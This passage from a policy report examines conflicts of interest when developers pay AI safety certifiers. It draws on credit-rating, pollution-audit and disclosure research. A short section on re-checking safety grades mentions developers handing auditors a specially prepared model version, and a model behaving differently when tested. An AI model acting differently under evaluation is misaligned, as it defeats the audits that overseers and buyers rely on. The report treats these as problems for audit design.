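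The risk of exposure restrains the agency. If it rates an investment Good after finding it bad, and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore lies when the fee exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the value of its future business. Suppose its future business is worth $20 million and a false Good has a 10 per cent chance of exposure. Lying then costs the agency $2 million on average, so a fee of $1.5 million is not enough to buy a false Good. If a strong economy cuts the chance to 5 per cent, the expected cost falls to $1 million and the same fee is enough.

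The fee an issuer will pay depends on how many investors would believe the rating. Bolton and colleagues assume that some investors are trusting and take ratings at face value, while others are sophisticated, understand the agency's incentives and ignore a Good rating when they expect agencies to lie. The more trusting investors there are, the more a false Good rating is worth to the issuer and the more the agency can charge. Inflation is therefore more likely in a boom, when defaults are rare and investors check less. Agencies also have more reason to favour large or repeat clients. Nearly all of an AI certifier's clients would be large or repeat ones, because there are only a handful of leading developers.

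Buyers could judge this temptation better if they knew the size of the fee. *Seller paid Ratings* (2022) suggests that agencies might have to disclose their fees, as underwriters of US securities already disclose their commissions. The theory of Bolton and colleagues implies that buyers would learn more from the fee if they also knew the certifier's total income from the same client.

With two agencies, the issuer can again shop for ratings, even if both agencies are honest. If one says Good and the other says Bad, the issuer publishes only the Good rating, and trusting investors overvalue the investment. The issuer may then set a price so high that only trusting investors buy, shutting out sophisticated investors who would have bought at a fair price. Bolton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total gain from investment is smaller with two honest agencies than with one,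 although two ratings could have given investors more information.

Competition can also make agencies more honest, because it reduces what they can charge. A second Good rating adds less to the price of an investment than the first, so each of two agencies earns less from a lie than a monopolist would. In some cases two agencies stay honest where a monopolist would lie, and competition is then better. But competition also reduces the future profits that an agency risks by lying. In a two-period version of their model, Bolton and colleagues let those profits depend on the number of agencies, and the two effects cancel out. Two agencies are then honest under the same conditions as one, which leaves only the harm from shopping, so monopoly always does better. They have not tested this over more than two periods.

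Two agencies do better than one if the issuer must buy both ratings. Neither agency then has to please the issuer to be paid, the issuer can't hide either rating, and investors get two opinions.

A milder remedy is to require the issuer to pay before it learns its rating, and the agency to publish every rating it has been paid for. With payment upfront, the agency gains nothing by changing a Bad to a Good. Both rules are needed, because an issuer that has paid upfront can still hide a bad rating, and publication alone does not stop an agency from inflating a rating to earn its fee. Even under both rules, an agency that already has its fee has less reason to investigate carefully, so Bolton and colleagues want a regulator to check the agencies' methods. For AI, that would mean setting a minimum assurance level for each grade. The developer's long-term relationship with its certifier is harder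 to regulate, because a developer that pays upfront this year can still choose another certifier next year.

### When reputation is not enough

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, test rating agencies' long-standing argument that they could not risk inflating ratings because their business depends on being believed. In their model, where an agency's reputation rises and falls with its record, reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates ratings every time.

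According to Bolton and colleagues' account of the paper, an agency can go through cycles in which it builds a reputation with accurate ratings and then exploits it by collecting fees for inflated ones. The agency can therefore be least reliable when it is best regarded, which is also when buyers rely most on its record.

Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, argue instead that issuer payment has been unfairly blamed, and that in equilibrium reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments of credit risk. Theory alone does not show which result holds, because whether reputation keeps ratings sound depends on how much an agency stands to lose and how soon.

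AI certifiers look more like the raters that reputation fails to restrain. A firm that only grades AI models gets all its income from complex products, and a new firm has no track record to lose. A large accountancy firm that also certified AI models would put its other business at risk if an inflated AI grade damaged its name there. An inflated AI grade is also less likely to be exposed than an inflated bond rating, because harm from an AI model is harder to trace than a default.

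### What informed buyers can undo

Buyers who know that developers shop among certifiers can discount the grades they see. How much this helps depends on whether they can tell how many certifiers a developer approached. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) studies this with honest agencies and fully rational investors, so neither dishonest ratings nor naive investors can cause the bias.

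In their theory, an issuer is considering a project that would lose money on average. The issuer knows no more about the project than investors do and uses ratings to decide whether to go ahead. Two agencies can each rate the project High or Low. One High rating is enough to make the project worth funding, and a second rating costs more to produce than its information is worth.

If investors can see which ratings the issuer has bought, the unraveling argument applies and the issuer has to publish them all. The issuer buys one rating and goes ahead only if that rating is High, which is the best outcome available.

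This arrangement fails if the issuer can contact agencies secretly. An issuer with one High rating is tempted to buy a second and publish it only if that rating is also High, since two Highs bring a better price. Investors who see a single High cannot know whether the issuer stopped there or is hiding a Low, so they pay a price between what the two cases would justify. That price is right on average, but the issuer goes ahead with some projects rated one High and one Low, which both it and investors would have rejected had both ratings been public.

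Sangiorgi and Spatt show that, unless ratings are expensive to produce, every equilibrium in which issuers contact rating agencies secretly is worse than the one in which contacts are open. When contacts are secret, issuers buy too many ratings, and the agencies profit from the extra sales. Issuers would be better off if they could prove that they had not shopped for ratings.

The three certifiers from the start of this section illustrate what a discount corrects. Suppose there are 100 safe models, each half a standard deviation above the pass mark, and 100 unsafe models, each half a standard deviation below it.

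| What developers do | Safe models certified | Unsafe models certified | Chance that a certified model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one certifier | 69 | 31 | 69% |
| Try three and publish the best result | 97 | 67 | 59% |
| Publish all three, with the majority deciding | 77 | 23 | 77% |

Hospitals that know about the shopping will put the chance that a certified model is safe at 59 per cent rather than 69, and pay less. They don't overpay on average, but they still can't tell which of the 164 certified models failed twice before passing. If a safe model does as much good as an unsafe one does harm, hospitals have reason to buy any certified model at a low enough price, and the total benefit falls from 38 units with one certifier to 30 with shopping. The discount doesn't protect patients, who are exposed to an unsafe model in 67 hospitals rather than 31.

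A public list of the certifiers that each developer had approached would do more. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's theory, the list does not need to include results, because buyers would draw the right conclusion when a listed certifier has no published grade. Skreta and Veldkamp likewise expect issuers to publish all their ratings once investors can work out how the decision to hide a rating depends on the asset's complexity.

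This result favours a register more than Farhi, Lerner and Tirole's does, because the two agencies in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model are equally strict, so sellers have no lenient one to turn to. A register is therefore more clearly useful if all certifiers must meet a common minimum standard.

There is some evidence that buyers discount inflated ratings in practice. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, finds that investors demand higher yields on corporate bonds whose ratings are biased upwards. But buyers can do this only if they are free to act on their doubts. A hospital whose purchasing rules require a grade of Good has to treat every Good alike. The same is true of an insurer or a court that gives a developer credit for holding a certificate. Skreta and Veldkamp think that rules of this kind probably encouraged shopping for bond ratings.

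### Models built for AI

Two recent models apply this kind of reasoning to AI. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how the government should reward private regulators for thorough work in "regulatory markets". Under this proposal, the government sets safety targets, and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet the targets.

Each regulator chooses between high quality, which costs it 1 unit of profit, and low quality, which costs nothing. In the main example, a high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and a low-quality one never does. Companies can see which kind they face before deciding how to behave. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a high-quality regulator. In this evolutionary game, the 50 regulators and 50 companies tend to copy others who are doing better instead of calculating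 their best strategy.

Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company caught. If companies behave safely only when watched, a high-quality regulator catches nobody and earns −1, while a low-quality regulator earns 0. Regulators learn to do poor work, and companies become unsafe. Bova and colleagues recommend a "vigilant" payment instead, which every regulator receives unless it misses unsafe behaviour that comes to light later. A high-quality regulator then earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, while a low-quality one loses its payment and earns 0.

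High-quality regulation does not become universal. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, even a high-quality regulator often loses its payment, so it does better if it stops trying. If the payment is too large, regulators will hold back companies whose work carries little risk.

The game shows that paying certifiers only for the faults they find can undermine thorough auditing, and that a different payment scheme can fix this. It reveals little about payment by developers. Companies in the game cannot choose their regulator, and a regulator's income from a company does not depend on how lenient the regulator is, so neither shopping nor catering can arise. The recommended scheme also works only if the government can later find out what the regulator missed. If it can, the same penalty for missed faults could make a developer-paid certifier more careful, but the paper does not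 test this.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question by simulating the market for AI on a computer. Six AI companies, a regulator and several kinds of funder make decisions over 40 monthly rounds, while an evaluator publishes test scores and 51 groups of customers choose among the companies' models. In one version of the simulation, the companies, regulator and funders follow fixed rules. In the other, large language models play these roles and make decisions based on written descriptions of the situation.

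In an experiment on "evaluator capture", Dave and colleagues compared ordinary runs with runs in which the evaluator was a business that charged the companies it tested. In these runs, a company could pay to submit several times in a round and keep its best score, as some AI leaderboards have in effect allowed. Paying companies also got early information about how new tests would be scored, and some received extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions.

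| Change when the evaluator charges the companies it tests | Fixed-rule agents (30 runs) | Language-model agents (2 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration (sum of squared market shares) | +0.041 | −0.029 |
| Gap between published scores and what customers get | Not reported | +0.010 |
| Average share of budget spent on safety | Not reported | −0.011 |

Market concentration rose with one kind of agent and fell with the other. Neither change is well established, since the rise could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.20) and the fall comes from only two runs. Dave and colleagues take the reversal as a hint that the effect may depend on how the companies make decisions. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. Policymakers could not use it to determine whether evaluator fees would help or hurt the largest AI companies.

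The gap between scores and customers' experience is closer to grade inflation. It widened in both language-model runs, by 0.011 and 0.008. Theory predicts this when companies can keep the best of several noisy scores. The experiment builds in that practice, so the result is a check that the mechanism still operates alongside many other influences, not independent evidence for it. The experiment also changes several things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the fees from that of early access or extra money.

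The simulation has only one evaluator, which never relaxes its standard and has no reputation to lose. It therefore cannot show what happens when developers choose among rival certifiers, or whether a certifier would sacrifice its reputation for a fee.

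## Experiments on auditors paid by the firms they check

In 2009, a team of economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat randomly chose 233 of 473 industrial plants to receive environmental auditors whom the plants neither picked nor paid. The other 240 went on hiring their own. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares the auditors' reports with independent measurements over two years. The trial provides evidence, which theory alone cannot, of how much audit reports can be distorted in practice.

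### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with a high potential to pollute to file an audit every year. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. On paper, the scheme had safeguards: audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report.

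Firms commonly choose and pay their own auditors. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audit schemes in other fields for lessons about AI. In all six schemes that used private third-party auditors, from organic food to company accounts, the audited party chose and paid the auditor.

In Gujarat, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the samples they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

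Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to re-measure a random fifth of the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

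Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in boiler smoke. The colleges found that only 41 per cent were.

| Share of readings | Plant hires auditor: audits | Plant hires auditor: back-checks | New arrangement: audits | New arrangement: back-checks |
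|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Auditors hired by the plants therefore wrongly passed about 29 of every 100 readings. The new arrangement cut that to about 5. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them, so better firms joining the new scheme cannot explain the change.

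The back-checks showed that the cluster of readings just below the limit came from false reporting, because they found no such cluster in the actual emissions. Without the back-checks, the cluster could have meant that plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, as the theories of grade boundaries predict.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new arrangement was lower by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The average depends on a few very dirty plants and shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped, but Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings are genuine. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

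The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small violations. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent of cases. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. An accurate AI grade would likewise change a developer's behaviour only if a bad grade made it lose sales, insurance or permission to operate.

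### Which part of the package worked

The trial didn't test central payment on its own. Every plant in the new scheme got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together, with the bonuses added a year later. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. Raji and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that audits are more accurate when the audited firm doesn't pay for them, which goes further than the design allows.

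They also doubt that the parts would work alone. An auditor who got a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If auditors were back-checked but firms still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still win business. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of sampling would still have reason to skip it.

The bonuses started a year after the rest of the scheme, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new scheme had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

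Late in the trial, auditors who had recently had a reading re-measured in a back-check became more accurate at plants that still hired and paid them. If that result holds up, a regulator could improve developer-paid AI certificates by checking some of the work, without first changing who pays. The support for such a policy is thin, though, because it comes from a few months of data and a comparison the trial was not designed to make.

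### Bias without intent

An auditor who reports a sample that nobody took knows the number is false, but a certifier can also favour a client while sincerely trying to be fair. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction" and argues that professionals often don't realise how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

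Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. They asked half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor (p = 0.037).

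The auditors' answers differed even though nobody's income depended on them. The auditors were also on their guard. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias". But the experiment had no neutral group, so part of the gap may be extra caution on the investor's behalf. When the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

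A second experiment tested whether people can set a client's interests aside when they are paid to be accurate. Moore and colleagues put 112 volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each, to negotiate the sale of a company. Afterwards each agent gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a panel of professors' estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.1 million, and people who underestimate their bias this much are unlikely to correct for it.

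Some of these agents got a flat fee, some got a payment tied to the sale price, and some had the hope of further work from the client. The form of payment had no detectable effect on their private estimates. In a third experiment, getting to know the client had no detectable effect either. But the payment experiment had only about nine agents in each combination of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The agents were also advocates, which auditors are not supposed to be, and $3 is a weak incentive to reconsider.

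Even so, the results give reason to doubt that a flat fee would make a certifier neutral if the developer still chose the certifier and the certifier still thought of the developer as its client. They also suggest that the threat of fines reduces fraud more than it reduces unconscious bias. The Gujarat auditors changed their reports quickly when their incentives changed, probably because so much of the false reporting was deliberate.

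### Telling buyers about the conflict

A cheaper remedy is to let the developer keep paying for the certificate and disclose the payment on it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that such disclosure can make matters worse. The full results are in Cain's dissertation of the same title.

The experiment used 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimates were accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of those cases, the estimator saw a notice disclosing the adviser's incentive.

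| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, no notice | Adviser paid for high estimates, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The notice led advisers to inflate their suggestions by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, so their estimates rose. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect, and may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

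The coin jars are an awkward test because people tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. The average estimate with a notice was almost exactly right, although individual estimates were further off. Cain therefore ran a larger experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four real houses, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those paid for high estimates suggested $236,000 without a notice and $255,000 with one, even though each adviser kept the same partner for all four rounds and risked losing that person's trust.

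Other researchers have not always found the same effect. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) describes an experiment with 202 students in which investors could walk away, so advisers had a reason to appear honest. Advice was off by an average of 20 points when the advisers' conflict of interest was secret and 15 when it was disclosed, a difference that could be due to chance. When the conflict was disclosed and investors could also pay to have bad advisers fined, the error fell to 10 points and investors earned the most. The power to fine had no such effect when the conflict was secret.

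Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that favourable experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A hospital reading an AI certificate would have no such clue. The fines in Church and Kuang's experiment also depended on a known right answer, since the experimenters fined any adviser who missed the true value by more than 10.

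In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) gave advisers reputations to protect and still found that compulsory disclosure can increase bias. They add that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but the clients in their experiment were the people relying on the advice, whereas AI certifiers compete for developers. The evidence they cite from outside the laboratory is also mixed. A Massachusetts law on disclosing drug companies' payments to doctors reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, while a 2012 federal law barely changed average payments but concentrated them on fewer doctors.

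Some economists have suggested disclosing rating agencies' fees. Disclosing certifiers' fees could still help insurers and other expert buyers who know how to adjust for the conflict of interest. For everyone else, removing the conflict looks more promising. Robertson (2011) found that an unbiased adviser improved lay people's performance more than anything else did, and that lay people were poor judges of when they needed one.

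### Re-checking an AI safety grade

Some AI safety evidence would be as easy to back-check as factory smoke. If a certifier reports that 12 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, a second laboratory can run a fresh set of attacks against the same version of the model. Running them unannounced through an ordinary customer account could also catch a developer that had supplied a specially prepared version for the audit.

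If a model's true failure rate is 2 per cent, two honest certifiers running 1,000 attacks each will differ by more than a percentage point about one time in ten, purely by chance. The Gujarat bonuses were based on differences averaged over several pollutants, and most auditors had several plants, so chance mattered less. An AI certifier might have only two clients a year, so an honest one could lose its bonus because of one unlucky set of attacks.

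Other parts of a safety grade have no agreed measurement to repeat. A certifier may have to judge whether a safeguard would stop a determined expert, or whether a pattern in a model's activations means that the model behaves differently when tested. If a second certifier disagrees, there may be no way to tell who is right. Paying the two to agree could encourage both to use the same methods and make the same mistakes. These judgments resemble those in the accounting cases, where a client relationship shifted opinions even though nobody made up a number.

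The small number of developers and auditors causes further problems. Raji and colleagues would have a regulator or accreditation body assign certifiers at random, which would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one. But if there were only three certifiers, each would expect to meet the same developer again soon, and could hope for consulting work in the meantime. Reassigning certifiers every year would also waste what they had learned about the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to understand a client, and the higher assurance levels for AI audits would take years. But longer assignments also make auditors more familiar with the company, and Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 factory audits in which monitors were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before.

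With so few AI audits, a regulator could afford to back-check all of them instead of one in five. Duflo and colleagues also think auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but they add that recent US history shows this is not enough without oversight.

The Gujarat trial would be difficult to repeat with AI developers. With three companies in each group, one company's bad year could hide the effect. Researchers could instead assign certifiers at random to individual model releases and have a second team repeat the measurable tests on each one. That would produce more comparisons, but a developer that got an honest report on one release might improve the next, whoever audited it.

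## Records of credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

The evidence on rating agencies comes from the grades they issued, the interest investors demanded and what later happened to the bonds. Nobody has assigned agencies to bonds at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors and factories. Much of the evidence concerns bonds made from pools of loans, whose ratings failed worst in 2007 and 2008.

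To make such bonds, an investment bank might buy $100 million of loans and sell bonds backed by the borrowers' payments. It divides the bonds into classes, called tranches, that take losses in a fixed order. Suppose the bottom tranche is $5 million, the middle one $15 million and the top one $80 million. If borrowers fail to repay $10 million, the bottom tranche loses everything and the middle one loses a third. The top tranche loses nothing until losses pass $20 million, so it can deserve an AAA rating even if none of the loans does. The bank wants this tranche to be as large as possible, because AAA bonds pay less interest and because regulations encourage banks, insurers and pension funds to buy highly rated bonds. If AAA bonds pay 0.3 percentage points less than AA bonds, the bank saves $30,000 a year for every $10 million it can move from AA to AAA.

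A mortgage-backed security is a bond backed by home loans. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is backed by company loans, bonds or tranches of other pools. Between 1997 and 2007, AAA tranches made up 84 per cent of the rated value of a large sample of CDOs, while 12 per cent of rated company debt was AAA.

### Adjustments to the agency's own model

Those figures come from *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012), which uses one agency's records on 916 CDOs. Griffin and Tang's later work identifies the agency as S&P. The records include the output of the agency's risk model, which estimates how much of a pool might be lost in an extremely bad outcome. If that estimate is 30 per cent, then under the model, the other 70 per cent can be rated AAA.

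Under the model, an average of 63.4 per cent of a CDO could be rated AAA, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5 per cent. In the 2009 draft of the paper, Griffin and Tang call the 12.1-point difference an "adjustment". The adjustment was smallest in 2003 and 2004, then grew every year to 18.2 points in 2007.

The best predictor of how much a rating agency added to a CDO's AAA tranche was how small that tranche was under the agency's model. An experienced manager, or insurance left out of the model, could be a good reason for an adjustment, but these features explained very little of the adjustments. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest modelled AAA tranches, the modelled share was 42.6 per cent and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. Where the modelled share was already about 85 per cent, the agency added almost nothing. CDOs with quite different risks therefore ended up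 with AAA tranches of similar size.

By July 2009, the AAA tranches of CDOs with large adjustments had suffered more downgrades than those of other CDOs. If the adjustments had reflected sound judgment, these tranches should have held up at least as well as the rest. Griffin and Tang's estimates imply that ten extra points of adjustment raised the odds of a worse downgrade by roughly 20 to 40 per cent, depending on what else they controlled for. They can't rule out that the agency was responding to some feature missing from their data, but any such feature did not make the bonds safer.

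Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had not applied its own published standard. Each grade had a maximum probability of default, which the model used as an input. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's limit for AA. After that, most new CDOs met the AAA limit, although Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. The agency kept monitoring older CDOs under the looser limit. Using the looser limit added only about 2.7 points to the average AAA tranche, much less than the adjustments did. With both removed, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

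This is unusually direct evidence of looser standards because it compares the agency's grades with the agency's own model and rules rather than with what investors learned after the crash. It doesn't cover errors in the model itself. Luo and Tang suggest these were also large, since a better default model would have cut the amount of AAA-rated CDO bonds by 12 per cent on average.

Staff within one agency could also judge the same pool differently. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) found that the division that issued new ratings made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored existing ones, which had different financial incentives. CDOs rated using more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later.

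### One rating or two

Generous adjustments look like catering by the agencies, but shopping by issuers could also have raised ratings. If issuers shopped, a bond with only one published rating should be riskier than it looks, because the issuer may have withheld a lower rating from another agency. A second AAA would be reassuring only if the second agency had reached it independently instead of matching the first.

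Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, compared downgrades of securities with one, two and three ratings, using 30,499 securities held in the pools of 534 CDOs. Among securities of the same type and age, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three. The raw figures show the opposite pattern. By January 2008, the agencies had downgraded 13 per cent of the securities with one rating, 16 per cent of those with two and 22 per cent of those with three, but most of the single-rated securities dated from 2004 and 2005, before lenders made the worst loans.

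S&P had rated 70 per cent of the single-rated securities, and the ones it rated alone were the most likely to be downgraded. Its model for CDOs backed by company debt treated defaults in different industries as unrelated, which made pools look safer. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P warned that it might downgrade tranches from 18 deals, 14 of which only S&P had rated. This is consistent with issuers shopping for the most lenient model. But only about 6 per cent of the securities in the study had a single rating, too few for this kind of shopping to explain the collapse. For AAA securities, one comparison put the extra risk associated with a single rating at 13.8 points, while another gave an estimate of 7.7 points that could be due to chance.

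Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite in 2,790 CDOs with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. Investors found a second rating reassuring, and accepted about 0.05 percentage points less interest when both S&P and Moody's had rated a CDO. Even a saving of 0.04 points on an average deal was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer, three times a typical rating fee. But CDOs rated by both agencies did worse. The odds of breaching the default conditions in the prospectus were only about 37 per cent as high for a CDO rated by one of the two agencies as for a CDO on whose AAA tranches both agreed.

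| | Benmelech and Dlugosz | Griffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they followed | Securities inside CDO pools | The CDOs' own AAA tranches |
| Meaning of "one rating" | One of S&P, Moody's and Fitch | S&P or Moody's, but not both |
| Share with one rating | About 6% | About 11% |
| End of the ratings data | January 2008 | June 2010 |
| Which did worse | One rating | Two ratings |

When Griffin and colleagues restricted their analysis to the type of CDO that Benmelech and Dlugosz had used, they still found that those with two ratings did worse. The studies may conflict because they measured losses at different levels, or because the later data include many more downgrades. The later study is better evidence about the CDOs that investors bought, but the earlier one may still be right about shopping for ratings on the securities inside them. The later result also varied by agency. CDOs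 rated by S&P but not Moody's had fewer downgrades than those rated by both, while those rated by Moody's but not S&P did about as well as those rated by both once Griffin and colleagues accounted for the initial interest rate.

### Matching a rival's assumptions

Griffin and colleagues then compared the two agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. For the same pool, the estimated chance of default differed by 30 per cent on average, and the assumed tendency of loans to default together differed by 57 per cent. But when both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other nearly always did too. Across the full sample, their ratings matched for 96 per cent of the money in such tranches.

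Adjustments to the models' results closed much of the gap between the agencies. When Moody's model allowed ten points more AAA than S&P's, S&P granted about seven points more than its own model allowed. In the reverse case, Moody's granted about 3.5 points more than its own model allowed. Honest agencies setting their standards independently should not produce this pattern. A banker could tell one agency's analysts what the other had said, even though S&P would not have asked Moody's for its assumptions.

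S&P's adjustments also tended to be lower when Moody's model was the stricter one, which fits the theory of competitive pressure less well because S&P was then in no danger of losing the deal. Bankers may have sized the top tranche to suit Moody's model, which would move the final result away from S&P's model in both directions. The actual AAA share was closer to the result of Moody's model, differing from it by 6.5 points on average, compared with 8.4 for S&P's. S&P may also have had other information that happened to support adjustments in the same direction as Moody's assumptions.

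Later downgrades help to distinguish between these explanations. If the adjustments had reflected useful extra information, they should have made the ratings more accurate, but at both agencies larger adjustments predicted more severe downgrades. And where S&P had originally considered a pool riskier than Moody's had, S&P later downgraded the CDO further than Moody's did, although the agencies' matching grades had hidden that initial disagreement.

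### What investors noticed

Bolton and colleagues' theory implies that agencies will favour large clients. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compared mortgage-backed securities sold by large and small issuers between 2004 and 2006. Tranches from large issuers paid higher initial yields than similar tranches from small issuers, and later fell further in price. The difference appeared even among AAA tranches, so investors seem to have suspected that AAA ratings were less reliable when the issuer was large.

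The higher yields show that buyers corrected for part of a bias they could infer from the issuer's name, but this did not prevent the losses. Griffin and colleagues found no such correction for the agencies' adjustments, which most investors probably had no way to detect. Knowing the number of ratings on a CDO did not help either, because investors paid extra for a second rating that gave no protection. Buyers could easily identify an AI certifier's largest clients, but they would also need to know when the certifier had departed from its own test results.

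### The switch to issuer-pays

Every agency in these CDO studies charged issuers, so the studies cannot compare ratings that issuers paid for with ratings they did not. The agencies' earlier switch to charging issuers allows something closer to that comparison, because for almost four years before July 1974 Moody's charged companies for bond ratings and S&P did not.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because the bonds were the same, a change in the economy or in the quality of borrowers should have affected both agencies' ratings.

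The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. According to Jiang and colleagues, this lowered a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year for the average issuer in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating. A general change in S&P's methods would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

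This is the best evidence here that payment itself can raise grades, although the effect was small compared with the adjustments to CDO ratings thirty years later. The comparison is with Moody's, which already charged issuers. If S&P was too strict before 1974, its higher ratings could have been more accurate. Only later defaults could show whether they were.

### New competitors

Competition between agencies may matter more than payment by issuers alone, because an issuer can't threaten to leave if no other agency will rate its deal. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a 2007 press report that Moody's share of commercial mortgage deals fell from 75 to 25 per cent after it raised its standards. One episode can't show how typical this was, but any agency considering stricter standards would have had a clear warning that it could lose business.

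From the late 1990s, Fitch was a serious third competitor to Moody's and S&P in rating company bonds, and its market share varied by industry and over time. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this variation to study the effect of competition. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched the market's view of risk less closely and became worse at predicting default. All three changes suggest that Moody's and S&P loosened their standards to keep clients.

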